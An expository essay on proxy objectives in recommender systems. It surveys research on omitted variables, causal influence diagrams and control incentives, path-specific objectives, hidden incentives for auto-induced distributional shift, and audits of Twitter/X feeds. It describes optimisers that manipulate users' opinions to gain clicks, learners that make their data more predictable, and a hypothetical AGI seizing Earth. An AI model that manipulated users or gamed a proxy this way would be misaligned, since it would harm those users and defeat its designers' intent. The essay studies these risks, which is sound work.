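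The most demanding assumption is that the designer can list the attributes and knows how much each one matters. A designer who could fully specify true utility might as well give it to the optimiser. The method is most useful when a quantity is known to matter but is impractical to measure continually. For example, a company might survey its users' well-being four times a year but be unable to measure how each recommendation affects it. But no one can calculate a sensitivity for a variable that isn't on the list. If the recommender kept people awake at night and nobody had thought to include sleep, the four sensitivities would be the same as if it had no effect on sleep.

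A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, find conditions under which such proxies also lead to bad outcomes. Suppose the recommender's designers include all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. Revenue ends at 9.85 and the others at 0.99 each, for a true utility of 12.8. That is worse than the 14.1 they would have got by leaving out diversity and well-being.

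Testing whether the optimiser's values agree with people's may not catch such an error. In one of Cross and colleagues' examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. It values three of the settings as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this AI. These results show that a harmful proxy can pass the test, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

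### Objections to the general claim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about an idealised optimiser. There are several objections to inferring from them that real systems will "often" push ignored variables to extremes, as Russell claims.

Russell's claim was about the things a system affects, so the weights inside a deep learning system are not a counterexample. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, adjusts the numerical weights of a large network until it scores well. Most weights never reach extreme values, even though training applies strong optimisation pressure and the objective doesn't mention individual weights. In very wide networks with a certain standard starting point, the average change in a weight approaches zero. But a recommender whose weights are all close to zero could still show every user the same kind of video.

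A more serious version of the objection is that training a system on a score doesn't ensure that the system will look for every way to raise it. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, but if asked to choose its own reading, it wouldn't pick the most predictable text available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy goes as high as it can, and no theorem establishes this for a trained network. One reply is to count the developers as part of the optimiser. If a company tries hundreds of versions of its recommender and always keeps the one that earns most, revenue goes up whether or not any version itself optimises for it. One would have to measure how far this process goes, and it may stop well before diversity reaches zero.

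Uncertainty might also restrain an optimiser. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post about artificial general intelligence on the forum LessWrong, argues that extreme settings are attractive only to a system that knows its environment perfectly. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Before turning the solar system into a paperclip factory, the AI might consider the risk of undiscovered physics, or of distant enemies who would notice the power output. It would have reason to learn more first and to avoid steps it couldn't reverse. In a later comment, the author accepts that Russell is right about textbook optimisation, where one can try any values in any order, whereas in the real world some choices permanently rule out others.

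The best reply in the discussion is that gathering information can push variables to extremes. One commenter observed that a telescope good enough to look for those enemies would use a sizeable share of the Earth's resources. Another pointed out that complete control of the Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards, and that an AI might take it without doing anything irreversible. The author didn't expect caution to protect people either, since an AI that had stored everyone's DNA might consider human extinction reversible.

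This kind of caution protects whatever might later help the optimiser's score. A recommender that is uncertain about next year's tastes may keep some unusual videos in circulation, but only as many as might raise its score. Protecting users' well-being helps its score only if unhappy users leave. Users would benefit more if the recommender were uncertain about what people value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Eckersley (2018), who argues that a system should always have some uncertainty about its objective.

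A modest target for the proxy score removes the pressure to take more from diversity and well-being, but it doesn't protect them. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a modest target is like Midas asking for less. In the table, the best possible outcome has a proxy score of 10, but the designers would have to know that number in advance. Even if they did, a recommender could also reach 10 with revenue and engagement quality at 5 and the other two attributes at zero, or with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. True utility is 10 in both cases, which is half the best value.

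Randomness in users' responses can also push the recommender towards a monotonous feed. In Stuart Armstrong's widget example, from the opening section, an optimiser with a target gained by reducing the variance of its results, because its expected score was minus the variance, minus the square of the gap between the average and the target. The same formula applies to the recommender with a target of 10. Suppose a varied feed earns an average proxy score of 10, with a variance of 4 because users respond unpredictably to unfamiliar things. Its expected score under the target is −4. A monotonous feed averages only 9 but has a variance of 0.25, so its expected score is −0.25 − 1 = −1.25. The optimiser prefers the monotonous feed, even though its average misses the target, because it makes users easier to predict.

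The argument also works without the square. Any smooth score with a peak at the target curves downwards on both sides, so it penalises scatter near the peak. If the designers instead gave full marks for anything between 8 and 12, small fluctuations around the target wouldn't lower the score, but the optimiser would still gain by making results outside that range less likely. How far it would go depends on how much control it has and what else it would have to give up to use that control. A recommender that can only reorder videos has far fewer ways to make people predictable than the AI in Armstrong's story, which could take over its supply chains.

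Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the optimisation itself, for instance with a quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks an action from some top fraction of those available, such as the best tenth. It is therefore less likely to pick the rare action that scores highest by sacrificing everything else. Someone still has to choose the fraction. If it is tiny, the quantilizer behaves much like an ordinary maximiser, and if it is large, the recommender may earn hardly more than with a random ranking.

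## Causal diagrams that show which variables an optimiser can move and has reason to move

The recommender's designers may not have the numbers needed to calculate the sensitivities in the last section. They may know only that the posts people read affect their opinions, which in turn affect what they click on. A causal influence diagram can represent this knowledge without numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out how to tell from such a diagram which variables an optimiser may have reason to move.

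In the diagram, a square decision node represents the optimiser's choice, a diamond-shaped utility node represents its score, and circles represent all the other variables. "Utility" here means the objective the optimiser maximises, not true utility. An arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An arrow into the decision node means that the optimiser knows that variable when it chooses. Analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system trained on a given objective would do.

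### A recommender that affects opinions and sleep

One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising content to make users click more predictably. If we add sleep, which nobody had thought to list in the last section, the arrows are:

- original opinions → the recommender's model of those opinions → posts
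- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks
- posts → sleep

In this diagram, the choice of posts is the decision and clicks are the utility. An auditor can use it to make two lists. The downstream list contains every variable that the arrows lead to from the posts: later opinions, clicks and sleep. The incentive list contains clicks and the downstream variables that lead to clicks, so it includes later opinions but not sleep.

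The incentive list matches the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved. A control incentive is a reason to influence a variable because doing so changes the optimiser's score. A diagram permits a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to utility. The criterion therefore flags opinions but not sleep.

Original opinions are on neither list. The recommender would get more clicks if it could change them, but they existed before it chose anything. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used a broader definition that included such variables. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that, under that definition, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.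 The later definition requires the optimiser to have some influence over the variable.

### Why the diagram only permits an incentive

The formal definition compares two amounts of utility. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the optimiser knows, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected utility. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

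E(U_{X_d}) ≠ E(U),

where both averages take into account what the optimiser knows when it decides. U is the utility under the optimal policy. U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if the optimiser kept to that policy but X took the value it would have had under d.

Suppose the recommender can show moderate posts, which leave users with mild opinions, or polarising posts, which leave them with strong ones. The table gives the clicks per 100 posts from three imaginary groups of users.

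| Users | Moderate posts, mild opinions | Moderate posts, strong opinions | Polarising posts, mild opinions | Polarising posts, strong opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | 20 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| Curious | 20 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Jaded | 20 | 25 | 40 | 30 |

Only the first and last columns can occur in practice, because each kind of post produces its own kind of opinion. Polarising posts therefore get more clicks from every group. With excitable users, they get 30. If those users saw the same posts but had the mild opinions that moderate posts would have produced, the recommender would get only 10. This difference means the recommender has a control incentive on opinions. If users instead had the sleep they would have had with moderate posts, the recommender would still get 30 clicks, so it has no control incentive on sleep.

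The same reasoning proves half of the criterion. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. The two amounts are equal in both cases. For the other half, Carey and colleagues construct an example for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to utility. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would be 0, so there is an incentive on X.

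This proves that some set of numbers creates an incentive, but the real numbers may not. Curious users click on half of all polarising posts whatever their opinions, so the recommender has nothing to gain by changing those opinions. The arrow from opinions to clicks still belongs in the diagram, because opinions affect how often these users click on moderate posts. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams can overstate incentives in this way, but they expected such cases to be rare, by analogy with a theorem about statistical dependence. An incentive can also be tiny. If curious users clicked on 49.9 polarising posts instead of 50 when their opinions were mild, the recommender would have a control incentive worth a tenth of a click, and the diagram would look the same. Everitt and colleagues say that their results don't help to compare the strength of incentives.

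Jaded users show that the criterion gives no direction either. They click on fewer polarising posts once their opinions are strong, so the recommender would earn 40 instead of 30 if it could leave their opinions alone. Since 40 and 30 differ, the definition counts this as a control incentive too, though the recommender changes these users' opinions at a cost to its own score. A flagged variable may therefore be one that the optimiser moves to raise its score or one that it moves in spite of the loss. (Whether a particular learning algorithm follows an incentive at all is a matter for tests.)

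### Side effects and sacrificed variables

Everitt and colleagues state that control incentives don't cover side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, there is no incentive to control it if no causal path leads from that variable to utility. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that recommends how much its users should eat to become fitter. Exercise makes people fitter and also dirties their gym clothes, but the system has no incentive to dirty the clothes, because dirtying them some other way would not make anyone fitter. Users' lost sleep is a side effect of the same kind.

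The criterion can also miss variables that an optimiser drives to their minimum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the recommender cuts content diversity to zero because diversity competes with revenue for space and attention. The obvious diagram has an arrow from the recommender's choice to each of the four attributes, and arrows from revenue and engagement quality to the score. No path to the score runs through diversity, so the criterion doesn't flag it. If we instead draw an arrow from diversity to the space left for other posts, and another from that space to revenue, the criterion does flag diversity. Both diagrams are reasonable, but someone who drew the simpler one would not predict the main result of the last section.

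The downstream list includes diversity in both diagrams, and it includes sleep. An auditor looking for omitted variables should therefore start with the downstream list and use the incentive list to decide what to examine first. The downstream list can be very long, though, and it leaves out unmodelled variables. It also doesn't show which changes are large or unwelcome.

### A missing arrow

Both lists depend on having the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams of one situation, in which a variable X affects utility. One diagram includes the arrow from X to utility and correctly shows a control incentive on X. The other omits the arrow, so no path runs through X and it shows no incentive. Yet the two diagrams can fit the same data perfectly, agreeing on how often each combination of values occurs under every policy the optimiser might follow.

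The recommender's designers could easily face this problem. Their logs would contain only moderate posts paired with mild user opinions and polarising posts paired with strong ones, so they could not tell whether the clicks come from strong opinions or directly from the posts. To find out, they would have to fill in the two middle columns of the table, either by changing users' opinions without changing the posts or by finding users whose opinions had changed for some other reason.

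The conclusion about sleep could change just as easily. If tired people click more, the diagram needs an arrow from sleep to clicks. Sleep then becomes a variable the recommender has an incentive to change, and that incentive may be to keep people awake.

Everitt and colleagues reply that many arrows follow from how the designers built the system. The designers know, for instance, that the score counts clicks and includes no measure of sleep. But they can't learn from their own code how tiredness affects clicking. For such cases, the 2019 paper sensibly suggests repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams. An auditor could then investigate every variable that any plausible diagram flags.

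### Removing the path

Once the diagram has flagged opinions, the designers can try to remove the path through them. Posts will still affect opinions, but the designers can keep those changes from affecting the score. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward. The recommender still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it has reason to choose posts that people want.

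The prediction must be about the user as he was before the recommender influenced him. A model trained on ordinary logs would learn that users click more on polarising posts after a week of reading them, and its predictions would restore the incentive to influence users. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post while collecting the data, but the designers would then learn very little about any one person. The model will also go out of date as people's interests change for ordinary reasons. If the designers update it, the opinions it treats as original will include any changes the recommender has caused in the meantime.

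Carey and colleagues warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If the designers remove the path through opinions but the recommender still gains from making users angry, it may choose much the same posts as before.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general version of the repair. They call a variable delicate, as political beliefs are, if it is hard to say what value it should have and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores each action only by its effects along paths that avoid the delicate variables. To calculate the score, the designers choose a default action and work out what values the delicate variables would have taken under that action. They then score every other action as if the delicate variables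 had those values.

If the default is moderate posts, the recommender scores everything as if opinions had stayed mild. With excitable users, moderate posts score 20 and polarising posts score 10, so it now chooses moderate posts. With jaded users, polarising posts score 40 and moderate posts score 20, so it still chooses polarising posts and changes users' opinions. The path-specific objective can also make things worse. Suppose jaded users with strong opinions clicked on only 15 polarising posts in 100. An ordinary recommender would choose moderate posts, because 20 is more than 15. A recommender with the path-specific objective would still score polarising posts at 40 and choose them, because its score would leave out the clicks lost by changing users' opinions.

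Farquhar and colleagues show the intended effect in a toy problem. An agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the agent scores its actions as if the person were still on the path, pushing the person gains it nothing, and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because its score includes nothing for rescuing them.

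The control-incentive criterion covers a single decision, but a real recommender makes many in succession. One solution is to treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision. Farquhar and colleagues instead take one step at a time and assume that the agent will follow its currently expected policy at all later steps. They then need an estimate of how the delicate variables would develop without the agent's influence. The most principled method is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is too difficult, the designers can use a rule for how the variables usually change, or freeze them at their present values, for example by predicting clicks from the user's original opinions.

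They tested all three methods in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Compared with ordinary training, each method slowed the drift in users' preferences, predicted clicks about as well, and took less than 15% longer to train. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random, because seeing a topic was enough to increase interest in it.

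The repair therefore makes a system safe only if changes that it has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. A single counterexample can show that a variable lacks it, but they doubt that anyone could prove a variable has it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. Their counterexample is a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A recommender that picked interesting content would radicalise him without any incentive to do so.

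The designers also need to know the correct diagram, measure things like beliefs, and decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific effects beyond a single time step, because the same intermediate variable would need one value for the paths that count and another for those that don't, and no real user can have both. A simulation can calculate both, but only if it represents the users accurately.

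### Control incentives and intention

The difference between excitable and jaded users resembles the difference between what people intend and what they bring about as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention so that it can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

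Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for control incentives. Under a given diagram, an agent can intend an outcome exactly when a path runs from the decision through that outcome to utility. But the two definitions can give different results for specific numbers. If excitable users already had strong opinions, moderate posts would earn 35 clicks, more than the 30 from polarising posts. The recommender therefore intends to give them strong opinions. If jaded users already had strong opinions, moderate posts would earn only 25 clicks, still less than 30, so the recommender doesn't intend to change their opinions, although it has a control incentive on them.

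Neither definition covers lost sleep. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also speak of indirect intent, which includes side effects the person was almost certain to cause. An auditor concerned with harm would want this broader notion, and would again look for those side effects in the downstream list.

Their account also suggests a test that doesn't require access to the system's objective. The tester makes sure an outcome will happen whatever the system does, and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. A recommender that intends to give people strong opinions should stop showing polarising posts to users who already have them. Ward and colleagues tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance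 was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin, so by the definition GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

The test can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. A change in behaviour is good evidence of intention only if the tester has changed nothing else that matters to the system.

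Ward and colleagues also cite a result by Richens and Everitt that is relevant to the problem of missing arrows. If an agent responds optimally to every change in its environment, an observer can work out the correct causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour. In principle, an auditor could therefore recover the diagram instead of guessing it. But the auditor would have to make many changes, including to users' opinions and sleep, and few systems respond optimally to all of them. Ward and colleagues limit their own definitions to one decision at a time and leave the extension to several decisions for later work.

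## Tests and audits of recommenders that change their users

A causal diagram can show that a recommender may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, but not whether a particular training method will produce one that does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built very small tests to find out. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its incoming data. Suppose a news recommender's objective is to predict which article each user will click. It can raise its score by learning more about its users. It can also make them more predictable, by changing their interests or driving away the people who are hard to predict.

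Some systems are supposed to cause such a shift. A good collision warning makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. Krueger and colleagues looked for shifts that raise a system's score in a way its designers didn't intend.

They call an incentive present if the behaviour in question would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance would explain, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues an incentive if it actually behaves that way.

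The news recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training corrects the recommender after each click using only the error in that prediction, because a user's later departure has no effect on the correction. A procedure that compares whole recommenders after a few weeks of use could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave. A recommender that leaves its users alone may therefore just be a weak learner. To address this, Krueger and colleagues made their tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should pursue it.

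### Two predictions and a shortcut

One test is for supervised learning, in which a learner makes predictions and then receives the correct answers. At each step it predicts two numbers, A and B, with no information to go on. Both vary randomly around 0, and the learner's loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. A always has a variance of 1. B has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for A was above 0.5, when B is exactly 0.

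The average squared error from predicting p for A is 1 + p². Predicting just above 0.5 instead of 0 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss but removes σ² from the loss at the next step, so it lowers the total loss whenever σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting just above 0.5 for A soon has an average loss of about 1.25. The second learner fails the test because it does better only by making B easier to predict. A recommender would be doing much the same if it showed a user a slightly less suitable article to make that user more predictable later.

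Ordinary training with gradient descent passed. Gradient descent nudges each prediction in the direction that reduces the present loss. For A, that direction is towards 0, because the calculation doesn't include the next value of B.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the loss function. This method trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. If a learner happened to predict more than 0.5 for A, its B was 0 and its loss was usually lower, so the method tended to copy it. Large populations often failed the test because they are more likely to contain such a learner. Short intervals made failure more likely still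 by giving the method more chances to copy it.

Gradient descent still pulled every learner's prediction for A towards 0, but the selection between learners worked against it. A company's choice between versions of its recommender could have the same effect, even if each version is trained only for the next click.

### Playing against one's own last move

A second test is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, choosing each time to cooperate or defect. The rewards are as follows.

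| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only its present reward, so it should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up present reward to improve its future situation.

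Agents with ordinary training again passed, but large populations with population-based training often failed. Some failed even with an interval of one step, so a longer time horizon can't fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its present reward, so cooperating now looks better than it is.

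They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with a method that maximised the total reward over an interval, agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no selection between learners. It failed in 10 of 30 runs by learning to cooperate, but only under starting conditions chosen to produce this result. Under other starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

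These learners had only one or two adjustable numbers, and the results are about training methods in use in 2020, so we can't infer from them how often a commercial recommender of that time or later would have failed. But the results show that an auditor who has read the loss function still needs to know how the developers trained the system and chose between versions.

### The simulated news recommender

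Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training in the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed. They used 20 recommenders and ran 20 trials with copying every 10 steps and 20 without copying. With copying, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

More accurate recommenders might change users more because they show users more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training had changed their users more than the others had, but below 60% they had changed them less. An auditor who tested only recommenders below 60% would have concluded that population-based training was harmless, or even helpful.

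As in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, users changed even when the recommender had no incentive to change them, and after a few hundred steps they were usually all of one type. A training method can therefore pass the unit tests and still produce a recommender that changes its users.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes one copy easier to predict, another learner gets the benefit. When there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy it has altered before the next round. Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to almost the level of ordinary training. Q-learning passed every run, but agents in one setting, with 10 learners and one step between rounds, still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

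Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. Users changed about as much as before under population-based training, and the recommenders learned more slowly without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies start with identical users who then become different, so what a recommender learns in one copy may be wrong in the next. Real groups of users differ from the start, so a company would probably have the same problem.

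### Predicting the change before release

Hiding the incentive also doesn't help if a company wants its recommender to plan ahead. By 2022, YouTube, Meta and others were working on recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that before releasing a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change people's preferences. They point out that otherwise, a recommender that completely overwrote its users' preferences would seem to perform well as long as the users stayed engaged.

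One method starts with an existing recommender's records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. A neural network learns to estimate each person's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they train the network until its estimates predict the recorded choices well. To simulate a new recommender, they have it offer a list, use the model to predict the person's choice, add that choice to the person's history, and repeat.

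The designers also need to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues choose some shifts in preferences that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far the new recommender departs from them. They do this without trying to define good preferences. One candidate for a safe shift is no change, which is crude because someone can learn to like jazz, for example, without being harmed. The other is the change that would happen if people saw randomly chosen items. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the recommender with users who could consider all the available content for themselves, but there are no such users to collect data from.

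The departure from a safe shift is

D = Σ E(x·u − x·u_safe),

where the sum runs over time, x is the item the person chose, u describes his preferences under the new recommender and u_safe describes what they would have been under the safe shift. The product x·u is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. If we draw items and preferences as arrows of length 1, this value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a recommender turns someone's preferences from 130° to 250° and then offers an item at 250°. The item is worth 1 to him now, but it would have been worth −0.5 with his original preferences. That item adds 1.5 to D, while the engagement score records only a perfect match.

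Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check the estimated preferences against the true ones. The users all began with similar preferences, but the simulation made users with certain other preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, measured by three sets of preferences. The penalised recommender's objective was the sum of these three values.

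| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, and it did so by recommending items that would have had slightly negative value for users who had kept their initial preferences. The short-term one shifted preferences in the same direction but less far. With the penalty, the long-term recommender stayed much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which might not seem slight to a company that had adopted long-term training to increase engagement.

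These figures use the simulation's true preferences. Carroll and colleagues' trained model instead estimated the long-term recommender's value at 1.28 under initial preferences and 2.05 under preferences after random items, although both true values were negative. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so designers could have used it to choose between the two, but it made the more harmful one look considerably safer than it was. Such a model has to predict how people will react to recommendations unlike those in the records, and a recommender that changes people's preferences a lot takes them further from the data. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would reduce the problem.

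They also warn that the simulation left out beliefs about the world, which real people's preferences depend on, and that people may not have fixed preferences to estimate. A large departure from the safe shifts is only a reason to investigate, because the list of safe shifts is bound to omit some harmless ones.

### An audit of Twitter

An audit of a recommender already in use needs no simulated users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, retweet, linger and so on.

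In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

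Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected the algorithm's tweets to be more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and to make readers feel worse about those opponents. The results supported all four predictions. The algorithm's tweets scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on anger than those in the chronological feed, where a standard deviation measures how much answers varied in the chronological feed. They scored 0.24 higher on both partisanship and hostility to opponents, and readers' feelings about their opponents were 0.17 worse. Readers also reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including a rise of 0.27 in anger and 0.12 in happiness. The researchers had predicted the rise in happiness but expected anger to fall, on the theory that companies choose algorithms that bring people back.

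Registering the hypotheses matters because an auditor who compares enough variables will find some difference by chance. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and their significant results still held after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. They found broadly similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets.

The participants said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the chronological feed, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted from political tweets.

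Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by how much that person said they wanted to see each one. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mostly because people gave low ratings to tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The re-ranking also raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's own side, so correcting one variable moved another, as when molasses replaced bran in Dantzig's diet. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this effect. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform has far more.

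The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged every tweet, though they would normally have scrolled past many. The audit shows which tweets the algorithm selected and how people felt just after reading them, but not whether the algorithm had longer-lasting effects on anyone.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-lasting changes. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 1,206 of them had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

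They found no effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The bad feeling that Milli and colleagues recorded after single tweets may therefore not build up over a couple of months. But switching the algorithm on did change people's opinions on policy and current events, which an experiment that measured only feelings towards the parties would have missed. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

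Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that people's political attitudes stayed the same when researchers switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence may persist after people stop using it. People who started using the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people who stopped using it kept following the accounts they had already chosen. By the end, those who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had never switched, even in a chronological feed.

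This also affects Milli and colleagues' baseline, the chronological feed. If the algorithm has already influenced whom someone follows, that feed contains some of the algorithm's effects, and comparing it with the algorithmic feed may understate them, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. A better baseline would require people who had never used the algorithm, but 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using it at the start.

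The explanation is uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Opinions also seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and results might differ on another platform or in another year.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment rose from 42% to 52%. In the four-attribute recommender, whatever competes with the objective for space falls to its minimum, but here news posts fell by more than half without reaching zero. We can't attribute that fall to engagement alone, since the owner's preferences may also affect the ranking.

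*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens if the ranking penalises hostility. A browser extension re-ordered X's algorithmic feed for 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them down for some participants and up for others. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University reports a change of about 2 points in each direction for the version published in *Science* in 2025.

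These effects are small, and their confidence intervals nearly include zero. Still, they show that a ranking can change feelings towards the other party within a week, at least when someone chooses the posts with those feelings in mind. The extension also made people less or more angry while they read, but the researchers found no difference in participants' emotions in the survey afterwards.

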